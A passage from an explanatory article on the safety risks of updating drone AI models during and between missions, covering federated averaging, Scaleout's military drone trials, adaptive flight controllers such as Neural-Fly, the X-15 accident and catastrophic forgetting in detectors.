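# Updating AI models on autonomous drones during missions: safety risks of continual and federated learning

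## How a drone's models are updated after deployment

Autonomous drones are uncrewed aircraft that fly some or all of a mission without continuous commands from a pilot. Many use machine learning for at least one task, most often recognising objects in camera images. A learned model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn sensor data into a detection, a prediction or a command. Engineers train the model by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce those errors. Running the trained model on new data, with its weights fixed, is called inference.

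Training can stop when a drone enters service, or it can continue on data from the places where the drone flies. Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of new data while trying to keep what it learned before. Federated learning means that each drone or ground station trains on its own data and shares only the changes to its model, which a server combines for the whole fleet. Both methods are meant to help the drone adapt to its surroundings, but the model in the air is then no longer the one that passed the original tests. It may have lost old skills or trained on its own errors. It may also crash the drone while trying something new, or receive a corrupted update from another drone.

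### The learned parts and the autopilot beneath them

A drone may carry several learned models. An object detector draws boxes around vehicles, people or power lines in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A landing model estimates whether the ground is flat and clear, and an obstacle model estimates how far away a branch is. A learned flight controller turns a desired movement into motor commands, and a learned planner chooses the route.

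These models run on top of a conventional autopilot, such as the open-source program PX4. The autopilot reads the gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite receiver, estimates the aircraft's position and tilt, and keeps it stable with handwritten equations. A common one is the PID controller, which computes a correction from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Retraining an object detector doesn't change the autopilot, so a drone with a faulty detector still flies level, but this protection is limited.

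Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes software for training models outside data centres, has published an account of one drone that makes the point well. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an aircraft whose object detector is the only part that learns from data. Everything downstream is ordinary code: geometry that turns a box in the image into a position on the ground, a scoring formula that ranks the targets, and a PID controller that steers towards the top-ranked one. The drone has no depth sensor, so it infers distance from apparent size:

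distance = focal length × true height ÷ height in the image

The true height comes from a list of known object classes. In an invented example, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle 3 metres high is 30 pixels tall in the image, so the drone places it 100 metres away. If an update leads the detector to mistake the vehicle for a class 4.5 metres high, the drone places it 150 metres away, and the steering code, though working correctly, directs the drone to the wrong spot. Scaleout averages many detections of the same target, and reports that this brought its estimates to within one or two metres in a field test. Averaging cancels errors that vary from frame to frame, but it doesn't help when the detector gives the same wrong class every time, which a bad update can easily cause.

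### Why change a model that already works

The case for updating is that a model's weights stay fixed while the conditions it operates in change. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* quotes Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, on how a model trained in the desert works poorly in a city. Scaleout (2024) argued that in a conflict zone, threats, landscapes and conditions change fast, and a model trained on older data loses accuracy when its users need it most. An opponent may also change camouflage to defeat the detector. Hellander repeated the case for updating a year later in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, where he called for models that people can adapt "in real time".

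Training fits a model's weights to the images in the training set, and nothing in the procedure constrains what the model does with images unlike them. It is much less clear how far, and how quickly, accuracy falls on such images. Scaleout, a firm that sells model updating, reports that low-contrast snow and heavy fog challenged its detectors in a winter test, but it gives no accuracy figure. None of the firm's statements cited here comes with a measurement comparing a fixed model with an updated one.

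The missing figure matters because it determines how fast an update has to arrive. If accuracy declines over weeks, retraining on the ground overnight is enough, and there is no reason to accept the risks of learning in the air. There is a case for updating in flight only when a change occurs and degrades performance within a single flight. A damaged propeller is a plausible example for a flight controller. The case is weaker for an object detector, because the drone can usually finish a bounded task or return home.

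Some companies are pursuing an alternative, which is to train models more widely before deployment. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a French firm that generates labelled synthetic battlefield images. Real footage is often too sensitive to move, too large for a battlefield radio link and too slow to label by hand. The partners therefore plan to use synthetic images for the first version of a model and field data for later ones. This wider training would reduce the need for updates, but developers cannot create images in advance of objects that do not yet exist.

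### Learning during the mission

An in-flight update changes a model's weights while the drone is flying. The change may take a fraction of a second for a flight controller that corrects for wind, or minutes or more for an object detector that trains on new images.

The first obstacle to retraining a model on the drone is hardware. Ultralytics (2026), which makes the YOLO family of object detectors, notes that a drone's computer can run a finished model but that retraining demands far more computing power. Running a model passes each image through it once. Training also works backwards from the error to every weight, which requires keeping intermediate results in memory, and repeats this over many images. The drone cannot simply carry a bigger computer. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* notes that more capable models need heavier, more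 expensive chips that draw more power, and small drones have little weight or power to spare.

The second obstacle is that a detector normally learns from images that a person has labelled, and no one is on board to label them. The drone can use its own outputs as labels, known as pseudo-labels, but it then risks training on its own errors. It can also ask someone on the ground to label the images.

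Eric Sturzinger and Mahadev Satyanarayanan of Carnegie Mellon University chose the second option in their work on survival-critical machine learning. Their paper, which Blakley (2024) summarises in *Learning to Survive*, describes an autonomous scout in hostile territory. The scout starts with an imperfect detector and a limited stock of countermeasures. During the mission, it selects a few images that may show a threat and sends them over a narrow radio link. A human labeller, helped by AI models in the cloud, returns the correct classes. The scout trains a new detector on the labelled images and starts using it before the mission ends. Better detection lets the scout counter more threats, so it survives longer and has more data to learn from.

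A toy calculation shows why early learning matters so much in such a setting. Suppose a scout meets ten threats, and each one it fails to detect destroys it with probability 0.4. If it detects half of them, it has a 0.8 chance of surviving each encounter and about an 11 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If training raises the detection rate to 90 per cent after the third encounter, the chance of surviving all ten rises to 38 per cent, or to 55 per cent if the improvement comes after the first. Blakley describes the core trade-off: a scout that avoids threats, or rarely meets any, does not collect the examples it needs to learn to recognise them.

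The theoretical model combines the arrival rate and lethality of threats, the speed of the human labeller, the bandwidth of the link, the accuracy of the detector and the stock of countermeasures. For the evaluation, the team used Hawk, its own software framework for learning during a mission, and DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. They varied the mission, the number of drones, the threats and the countermeasures, and compared learning during the mission with a fixed pre-trained model. Blakley concludes only that learning in the field "does show the potential for improved survivability". He reports no flight test. The result is based on image data and a mathematical model of a scout, so it is still unknown whether an aircraft could train safely while flying. The design also needs a working link to a human labeller, which jamming would cut, and jamming is a large part of the reason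 for wanting drones to learn on their own.

### Retraining on the ground between flights

In a between-flight update, a computer on the ground, rather than the drone, trains the model, and the new version is loaded before the next take-off. Scaleout calls this computer a Vision Ground Node and says in its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* that it can be a ruggedised server, a command vehicle or a laptop.

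In the loop Ultralytics describes, drones send footage to the node, which selects the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects. This selection is called active learning. An operator, who need not be a data scientist, labels the selected frames. The node then fine-tunes the detector by continuing to train it from its existing weights for a few passes over the new frames. Fine-tuning on new frames alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks.

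Hellander described the remaining steps in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* in September 2026. The node tests the candidate model against a benchmark. The candidate can also run beside the current model in shadow mode, where it produces detections that nothing acts on. Then an operator approves it. This pause for testing is the main safety advantage of ground retraining over in-flight learning, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the tests.

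Sending a model is much easier than sending footage. Scaleout's most-used detector, YOLOv8 nano, is about 10.7 megabytes, while the training footage runs to hundreds of gigabytes. Over a steady link of one megabit per second, the model would take about a minute and a half to send, and 100 gigabytes of footage would take more than nine days. Ultralytics says the local loop cuts the wait for an improved model from weeks or months to days and hours, but it publishes no trial to support the figure. Hellander says the aim is to produce several new versions within one day or one operation. Edge Infrastructure Review reports a claim by Latent AI that troops can update and refine models in under five minutes. Red Hat says it has demonstrated that a single operator can send new models to an entire fleet with no outside network connection. Faster updates would also deliver a faulty model to the drones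 sooner.

### One federated round, step by step

Ground nodes that retrain separately end up with separate models, so a unit operating in snow gains nothing from what a unit in a city has learned. Federated learning merges these models over repeated rounds without moving the footage. Clients, which may be drones but are more often ground nodes, train the models, and a server called the aggregator combines the results.

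1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to the clients.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes.
3. Each client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has. The difference is its update, and it sends this to the aggregator along with the number of training examples it used.
4. The aggregator combines the updates into one new model.
5. The aggregator sends the new model out, after whatever tests and approval the operator requires, and the next round starts from it.

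The rule in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging, is

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ/n) · uₖ

Here w(t) is the full list of weights in the shared model at the start of round t, and w(t+1) is the list at the start of the next round. Σₖ means adding up over each client k that took part. The update from client k is uₖ, nₖ is the number of examples that client trained on, and n is the total across all clients. The fraction nₖ/n is therefore the client's share of the data, and the shares add up to one.

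Suppose a single weight is 0.500 and three ground nodes have 600, 300 and 100 examples. The largest node's update would raise the weight by 0.10, the middle one's would lower it by 0.05, and the smallest one's would raise it by 0.40. The weighted sum is 0.060 − 0.015 + 0.040, or 0.085, so the new weight is 0.585. The smallest node supplied a tenth of the data but almost half of the net change, because the formula limits each node's share and not the size of its update. The formula also doesn't check the number of examples each node reports. Both gaps matter for poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model through its training data or the updates it receives.

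Updates from honest clients can conflict just as strongly. Engineers call the clients' data non-identical when it comes from different scenes. For example, a client trained only on snow and one trained only on streets pull the weights in different directions even when both work correctly, and the averaged model may not work well for either.

The formula also assumes that every client started the round from the same w(t), but in the field some will not. A node that loses its connection for three rounds comes back with an update computed from an old version of the model. Adding that difference to the current model applies a correction to weights that have since changed. Scaleout promises in its brochure that the updates of a reconnecting drone "merge automatically", but doesn't explain there how the software accounts for their age.

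Larger networks add a middle layer of combiners, which gather updates from nearby drones and vehicles before passing them on. Oracle says its portable Roving Edge Device, which Scaleout used as hardware in its trials, can serve as a combiner or as a client that trains on local data. It can also run the whole system alone when there is no outside connection, so a local command centre can keep running rounds with the clients it can still reach. In Scaleout's description of the military version, the clients are ground stations that each train on their own battalion's data. If one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, its update improves detection for all the others in the next round, but a mistake or a planted error would spread the same way.

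### What Scaleout has demonstrated

Researchers from Uppsala University founded Scaleout in 2018, at first to train models on the computers of commercial trucks. The company turned to defence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 it joined DIANA, NATO's accelerator programme for new technology, with a project named FEDAIR (Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon). In its announcement, Scaleout described updating models directly on drones, operator tablets and command posts. Oracle describes trials in which drones and ground units worked together and command centres acted as aggregators even while cut off from central command. Neither company reports the number of clients or training rounds, or the models' accuracy before and after the updates. FEDAIR therefore shows that the software can run on field hardware, but not how much the models improved.

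The flight evidence is from early 2026. At a test centre in Karlskoga, Sweden, at −18°C, an Airolit S1 drone ran the YOLOv8 nano detector on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer. By Scaleout's account, it processed about 30 frames per second while flying at roughly 20 metres per second, then found, ranked and pursued targets with no outside computing and no operator in the loop during the pursuit. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* also covers a winter demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, in which a drone picked out an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, all in under 320 seconds. Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate events, but Hellander gives the same −18°C for the Bofors demonstration, so they may well be the same event. The accounts describe only inference in flight. They mention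 retraining only when describing the ground stations, and a five-minute mission would leave little time for it in the air.

A demonstration with the Swedish Air Force, which Scaleout described in June 2026, tested what happens when a ground node loses contact. One node, ALPHA, was at an air base with a stable connection. The other, BRAVO, was in a laboratory in Uppsala, where the team degraded its connection and then cut it. According to the company's post, as reported by Tom's Hardware, BRAVO continued "inference and active learning at full frame rate" and stored its detections locally. When it reconnected, it sent its backlog in order of priority, starting with a signal that it was still running, followed by critical alerts, signs of drift in the data, model updates and routine telemetry.

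The sources don't establish whether BRAVO retrained its model while it was cut off. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* reports that field nodes proved able to continue training after losing contact, but the wording in Tom's Hardware supports a weaker claim. Scaleout uses "active learning" to mean selecting useful frames for a person to label, which does not change the model's weights. The backlog included model updates, which hints at some local training, but it was a list of priorities, not a record of what the node actually sent. BRAVO was also a laboratory computer, so even if it did retrain, that would show training on a disconnected ground node, not on a drone.

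Scaleout's marketing claims more than its engineering accounts support. The brochure states that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning", and the company's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, says Scaleout enables drones to "learn and operate" in Arctic conditions. The engineering account of the winter test describes no such learning. Hellander told TechRadar that small platforms typically run inference in flight, while controlled retraining and approval happen on a ground node or a more capable computer. He said a node that loses its connection keeps using its last approved model, which contradicts the brochure. Learning on board exists in research, he added, but "uncontrolled mid-mission retraining creates serious assurance problems".

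Hellander's account is more credible than the brochure, since his commercial interest would be in overstating how adaptive the product is. On that evidence, Scaleout's drones receive new model versions and do not change their own weights in flight. They have also barely been fielded. The company's software is in use under an active licence, but Tom's Hardware notes that the demonstrations precede any NATO procurement order or combat deployment. Hellander's "typically" is an informed impression of other manufacturers, not a survey, so some fielded drone may learn in flight. No public account of the Scaleout programme documents one.

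The hazards depend on where the weights change and on who can check them before they steer an aircraft.

| Route | Where and when the weights change | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight update | On board, within seconds or minutes | No independent test before use; training on wrong pseudo-labels; unsafe trial actions; forgetting |
| Between-flight update | At a ground node, within hours or days | Forgetting; wrong or poisoned training data; weak approval tests; an outdated model while the drone waits |
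| Federated rounds | At many clients, then at an aggregator, round by round | Poisoned updates; conflict between clients with non-identical data; stale updates; one faulty version across the whole fleet |

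## Adjusting a flight controller in the air

Scaleout's drones appear to keep their weights fixed in flight, but university laboratories have flown small quadrotors that update theirs. The updates changed the flight controller rather than an object detector. A controller needs no human labeller, because the drone's sensors show within a fraction of a second whether the last command had the intended effect. The researchers could also draw on adaptive control, the branch of engineering that adjusts a controller's settings while the machine is running. Certain adjustment rules from this field are proven to keep an aircraft stable under stated conditions. They work best when nearly all of the network stays frozen and only a few numbers change.

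### Fixed features and a few coefficients

An autopilot can calculate gravity and motor thrust fairly well, but not the force of the wind on the airframe. That force depends on both the wind and the drone's own motion. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, separated the two with the model

f ≈ φ(x) · a

Here f is the unknown force, and x describes the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands. A neural network turns x into a few numbers called features, φ(x). The coefficients a determine how much each feature counts in the current wind. The team trained the network before the flight and then froze it, so only the coefficients change during flight. Neural-Fly uses four features in each of three directions, so it has twelve coefficients. They act as the network's last layer, so changing them is a very small in-flight update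 to the network.

A computer on the drone repeats this loop 50 times a second:

1. It compares the drone's position and velocity with the planned ones. The tracking error s is the velocity error plus a fixed multiple of the position error.
2. It estimates the unknown force from the drone's acceleration by subtracting the forces it can calculate. This measurement, y, is noisy.
3. It corrects its current estimate of the coefficients, written â.
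4. It commands a force that follows the plan, reduces the tracking error and cancels the predicted wind force φâ. The autopilot converts that force into a tilt and motor speeds.

The correction in step 3 is

rate of change of â = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹ (φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term makes every coefficient decay slowly towards zero, at a rate set by λ. The middle term brings the predicted force φâ closer to the measured force y. The last term responds to tracking error. For example, a drone that keeps ending up too far downwind is meeting more force than the model predicted. R is the measurement noise, and P sets the size of the correction, which grows when the estimate is uncertain. The raised T means that each coefficient receives its own feature's share of the error.

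An invented example with one coefficient shows how the estimate converges. It uses only the middle term, with a correction of constant strength g:

new â = old â + g · φ · (y − φ · old â)

Suppose φ is 2 and the coefficient is 0.5, so the wind pushes with 1 newton. A gust raises the force to 3 newtons, which makes the correct coefficient 1.5. With g at 0.1, the first correction is 0.1 × 2 × (3 − 1), or 0.4. That raises the estimate to 0.9 and the predicted force to 1.8 newtons. The next four corrections bring the prediction to 2.28, 2.57, 2.74 and 2.84 newtons. Each correction removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, because g × φ² is 0.4. At 50 corrections a second, all five take a tenth of a second.

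### Neural-Fly in the wind tunnel

In 2021, the group at the California Institute of Technology had combined pre-trained features with adaptive control, but the drone tracked its path no better than it did with conventional controllers. Neural-Fly, a later version, outperformed them. The group collected training data by flying a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 metres per second. These twelve minutes of data were enough for training, which took five minutes on a desktop computer.

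The main difficulty was keeping information about the wind out of the features. A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt indicates the wind speed, and a network can learn to rely on that correlation. Such features would fail when the drone leaned for another reason. The team therefore trained a second network to predict from the features which of the six winds was blowing, and penalised the first network whenever the prediction was accurate.

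In the tests, the drone flew laps of a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in front of a wall of 1,296 fans, taking just over six seconds per lap. The table shows the drone's mean distance from the planned path in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
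| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with another drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 adaptive control and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) are established methods that estimate the unknown force directly, without learned features. Comparing Neural-Fly with and without its learned features is the best test of the learning itself, because both versions use the same update rule. The features cut the error by 42 per cent in still air but by only 22 per cent in wind of 12.1 metres per second, about twice the fastest wind in the training data. At that wind speed, Neural-Fly's error was 1.4 centimetres smaller than INDI's. INDI was at a disadvantage because its developers had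 designed it for faster control loops and motor-speed sensors that this drone lacked.

These were real flights, and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, did the learning on board. In the tunnel, though, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, roughly double the tunnel result at a similar wind speed.

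### What the stability proof promises

The proof tracks a quantity V that behaves like stored energy. With one coefficient and a drone of mass m, it is

V = m · s² + (â − a)² ÷ P

V is zero only when the drone is on its path and the coefficient is correct. A wrong coefficient makes the controller push with the wrong force, which can feed the tracking error and raise V. The last term of the update rule exactly cancels this effect, which is why the rule includes it. What remains shrinks V exponentially, apart from the contribution of outside disturbances. V therefore falls until the shrinking and the disturbances balance, and the position error ends up inside a bounded region:

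final position error ≤ C₁ · |d| + C₂ · |ε| + C₃ · (λ|a| + |rate of change of a|)

The expression uses the largest values over the flight. The first quantity, d, is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients could reproduce, and ε is the measurement noise. The last bracket grows with the decay term and with how fast the wind changes. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the drone and the controller's settings.

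The guarantee holds only if the planned path is smooth, the basic equations of motion are correct, and d and ε stay within limits. It also assumes that the drone produces the commanded force immediately and in full. Real motors have a maximum thrust, and O'Connell and colleagues leave behaviour near that maximum to further research. They measured a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds between sensing and command.

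The larger weakness is d. Flight data can show how large d was in the winds the team tested, but not how large it would be with ice on a propeller. The theorem would still apply with ice, but the region around the path would be wider, possibly wider than the gap the drone is flying through. To limit such surprises, the team restricted how sharply the network's output could change with its input (a Lipschitz bound). *Neural-ESO* (2026) also relies on such a bound in its stability analysis.

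### Corrections that are too fast, and flights that are too smooth

In the one-coefficient example, raising g from 0.1 to 0.45 makes every correction overshoot. The predicted force jumps from 1 newton to 4.6, then 1.72, then 4.02, swinging around the true value of 3 as it slowly settles. At 0.55 the swings grow, and the prediction goes from 1 to 5.4, then 0.12, then 6.46. The swings grow whenever g × φ² exceeds 2, which in this example means a g above 0.5.

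Delay lowers that limit. If each correction uses an error that is one step old, the swings start to grow at g × φ² = 1, which halves the safe range. One step of Neural-Fly's loop lasts 20 milliseconds, and the measured delay was about that long, so a rule that is stable when calculated without delay can oscillate on the aircraft.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail in ordinary code, because the theorem treats time as continuous and a computer works in steps. When O'Connell and colleagues first converted the equation for P into steps in the simplest way, P sometimes took values that the proof rules out. With a single coefficient, P would be negative and every correction would go in the wrong direction. The researchers switched to a two-stage calculation from the Kalman filter, a standard method of estimation from noisy measurements.

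Smooth flight causes a slower failure. Suppose φ falls to 0.05 in a steady hover and the force measurement is always 0.2 newtons too high. The correct coefficient is still 1.5, but the predicted and measured forces match only when the estimate reaches 5.5. Over several minutes the estimate drifts towards that value. The hover still looks steady, because the drift changes the predicted force by only 0.2 newtons. When the drone speeds up and φ returns to 2, the controller predicts 11 newtons of wind instead of 3, and pushes 8 newtons too hard until new corrections bring the estimate back down.

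Without a special rule, preventing drift requires persistent excitation, which means movement varied enough to keep revealing every coefficient. Making a drone wobble on purpose would provide it but worsen tracking. Neural-Fly uses the decay term instead. If each step of the example also removed 1 per cent of the estimate, the estimate in the hover would settle near 0.13 rather than 5.5. When the drone sped up, the controller would briefly undercorrect for the wind, which is usually safer than pushing hard in the wrong direction. The decay would also cause a small permanent error. In the earlier gust, the prediction would settle at 2.93 newtons instead of 3.

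### The X-15 accident

Oscillation in an adaptive controller has contributed to a death. The X-15 was a rocket-powered American research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It had no neural network and adjusted only three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A gain sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 monitored the frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered the gain when it detected oscillation there and raised it otherwise, to keep the gain as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains.

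On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the disturbance to an experiment on board. The aircraft's heading drifted, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the investigation also named Major Michael Adams's vertigo as a contributing factor, since it would explain why he did not notice the drift.

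The adaptive system hindered Adams's recovery after the spin had ended. In NASA's timeline, Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it at 10:34:30, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. NASA's history of the flight says that Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing until this oscillation stopped the system from reducing its pitch gain. He could not pull out of the dive, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

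The MH-96 therefore blocked the recovery from the spin but didn't start it. According to NASA's (2015) summary of a later review of the accident, engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless on its own. It became fatal in combination with other failures. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

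Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Their model of the MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller that allowed for the limits of the control surfaces completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because they had no flight recordings from the accident and their model never recovered from the spin, so they could not test the phase in which the real MH-96 caused the damage.

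### Later controllers and how far they have flown

Neural-Fly remains the usual reference point. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a simulation study, calls it the most prominent line of work on learned wind effects. Later projects have modified the update rule or let more of the network change.

Navid Azizan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept the form φ(x) · a but also learned the update rule during training. Tang, Sun and Azizan (2024), in *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated Mirror Descent*, replaced the usual rule, gradient descent, with a wider family called mirror descent. An exponent p determines which rule in the family is used. Setting p to 2 gives gradient descent, and the value learned in training was 2.2. The team trained the controller on winds of up to 6 metres per second. Its reported tracking error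 was 44 per cent lower than with gradient descent at 2 metres per second and 74 per cent lower at 10. The formula printed for this error lacks a square root, and if the figures follow this formula, the actual reductions were about 25 and 49 per cent.

All of these results come from a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Zewe (2025) mentions "real-world experiments" in the university news article *AI-enabled control system helps autonomous drones stay on target in uncertain environments*, but Tang and colleagues' paper contains none, and the same article says that tests on real drones are only now under way. The paper proves that the error shrinks to within a bound that depends on how far the learned features are from the true ones. Its update rule has no decay term, and the paper leaves more robust versions to future work.

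In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), Pan, Xing and colleagues at the University of Zurich retrained an entire control network during flight. Their method starts with a simple simulator of the drone. Every three seconds, three small networks learn the difference between the simulator's predictions and the drone's measured acceleration, and the average of their estimates is used to correct the simulator. Every five seconds, the control network trains in the corrected simulator, and the new version takes over. Training takes only about 1.5 seconds because the simulator is differentiable, meaning the computer can directly calculate how a small change in each of the control network's weights would alter the simulated flight.

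The project's best-known figures come from a separate, more realistic simulator. Under a strong constant push, the hovering error was 10.5 centimetres, 81 per cent below that of an L1 adaptive controller and 55 per cent below that of DATT, a learned controller whose weights stay fixed in flight. The team took these measurements after about 30 seconds, so they exclude the error from when the network was still learning. On a circular course with no disturbance, the retrained network's error was 16.7 centimetres, compared with 5.8 for DATT, but DATT crashed on the same course under the strong push.

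Pan and colleagues also flew two real quadrotors, one of them with 37 per cent extra mass and a fan blowing on it. The controller adapted to the wind within two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds. During the flight, a workstation on the ground with a powerful graphics card ran the training that updated the controller's weights, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone.

Two projects fall between these extremes, and both include real flights. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a quadrotor carrying an extra 350 grams adjusted 100 numbers, about 1 per cent of its network's weights. Its position error fell by 21 per cent on a figure of eight and 26 per cent on a circle. The team ran INDI alongside the learned model for robustness, so the experiment doesn't show how the quadrotor would fly with the learned model alone. *Neural Barriers* (2026)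 retrained a small network while a 38-gram quadrotor flew in a fan-made wind of 7.6 metres per second. The network learned from a buffer of up to 60 seconds of flight. Training began only once the buffer held enough data, so the drone flew without adaptation until the first new version was ready.

Some controllers adapt without changing any weights. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single network that adjusts to each aircraft through an internal memory of recent motion. It was tested on ten kinds of quadrotor. Because the weights stay fixed, the drone flies with the same ones that engineers tested on the ground.

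### Twelve numbers or a whole network

The Zurich control network has about 270,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, compared with Neural-Fly's twelve coefficients. In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues gave two reasons for not adapting a whole network. A drone's computer could not do it as fast as the control loop runs, and the altered network might give unpredictable commands that destabilise the aircraft. The Zurich work partly addresses the first problem by training on the ground and accepting an update every five seconds, but it leaves the second unresolved because it offers no stability proof. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the network's flying determines which data it learns from next, so errors in the corrected simulator can affect how well and how quickly it learns.

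A few coefficients are also much easier to supervise. With the features frozen, an engineer can cap each coefficient and calculate before take-off the largest force the learned part could command. Neural-Fly's published rule has no such cap, but one would be simple to add. Setting all twelve coefficients to zero removes the learned force and leaves an ordinary controller. No comparable check exists for 270,000 weights, because their combined effect can be found only by running the network.

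Because its features are frozen, Neural-Fly can represent only forces that those features can express, whereas a retrained network can in principle fit almost any force. But the Zurich controller fits its network to only the last few seconds of flight. In one simulated test, the push on the drone reversed direction every 15 seconds. After each reversal, the network took up to two updates, about 10 seconds, to adjust, even when the drone had flown under the same push 15 seconds earlier.

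## How new training erases old skills

The Zurich controller had to relearn how to fly under a push it had handled moments before, because training on newer flight data had overwritten what it learned. A flight controller recovers quickly, because flying under the old conditions again provides the data it needs to relearn them. But a detector that can no longer recognise power lines doesn't recover by flying past them, because no one is there to label the ones it misses.

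The loss of old skills during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989. Several remedies reduce it, but each requires more memory or computing time, or makes the model less able to learn the new task.

### Why the old weights move

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the current examples. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased, and every training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A detector's classes share weights. For example, the weights that pick out edges and textures help it detect both lorries and power lines. If the new images show only lorries, errors on power lines don't contribute to the gradient, so training does nothing to prevent weight changes that make the detector worse at finding power lines.

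Take an invented model with two weights. The gradient of the old task's loss is (2, −1) and that of the new task's loss is (−1, 1). A step of size 0.1 against the new gradient changes the weights by (+0.1, −0.1). The new loss falls by about 0.2, but the old loss rises by about 0.3. For small steps the general rule is

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives −3 here. A negative product means the new training damages the old skill, and a positive one means it helps.

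Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated this forgetting with handwritten digits. Each task used the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Accuracy on the first task fell as soon as ordinary training moved to the second, and fell further with later tasks. The team also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play on each game as a score of 1. Without protection against forgetting, the total across all ten games stayed below 1.

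It is hard to predict how much a model will forget by comparing how two places look. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derived limits on forgetting for a learner that sees each example only once, as a drone training on live video might. The limits depend on the amount of data per task, the distance between the tasks' best weights and the order of the tasks. They also cite earlier experiments in which forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar, an effect their formula doesn't capture.

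### Replaying stored images

Forgetting does not occur when a model trains on all its tasks together, because the weights then have to fit all of them at once. Replay approximates this with a small sample of old data:

1. After learning a task, the system keeps some of its labelled images.
2. When new images arrive, it mixes the stored ones into the training set.
3. It trains on the combined loss, so the stored images pull the weights back when the new ones would do damage.

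total loss = loss on new images + k × loss on stored images

The number k sets how much the old task counts.

Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026) tested replay in *Learning on the Fly: Replay-Based Continual Object Perception for Indoor Drones*, which is unrelated to the Zurich work despite the shared main title. They filmed two piloted drones in a laboratory and extracted 14,400 frames, then added 2,000 images of three similar-looking ground vehicles. A large vision model proposed labels for the video frames, and people checked every label. They then trained a small detector, YOLOv11 nano, on five classes one after another: the three vehicles, then drones, then people.

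The team compared three ways of choosing which old images to replay: picking them at random, picking those on which the current detector missed the most objects, and picking those on which the detector had deteriorated most since it first learned them. The table shows the final mean score across the five classes, from 0 to 100. The score is higher when the detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes. The figures in brackets show how much later training changed the scores on earlier classes, so a negative number means forgetting.

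| Memory budget | Random | Most missed now | Largest decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.2 (−11.7) | 78.4 (−9.5) | 83.0 (−5.3) |
| 10% | 75.1 (−3.4) | 82.2 (−5.6) | 86.5 (−1.4) |
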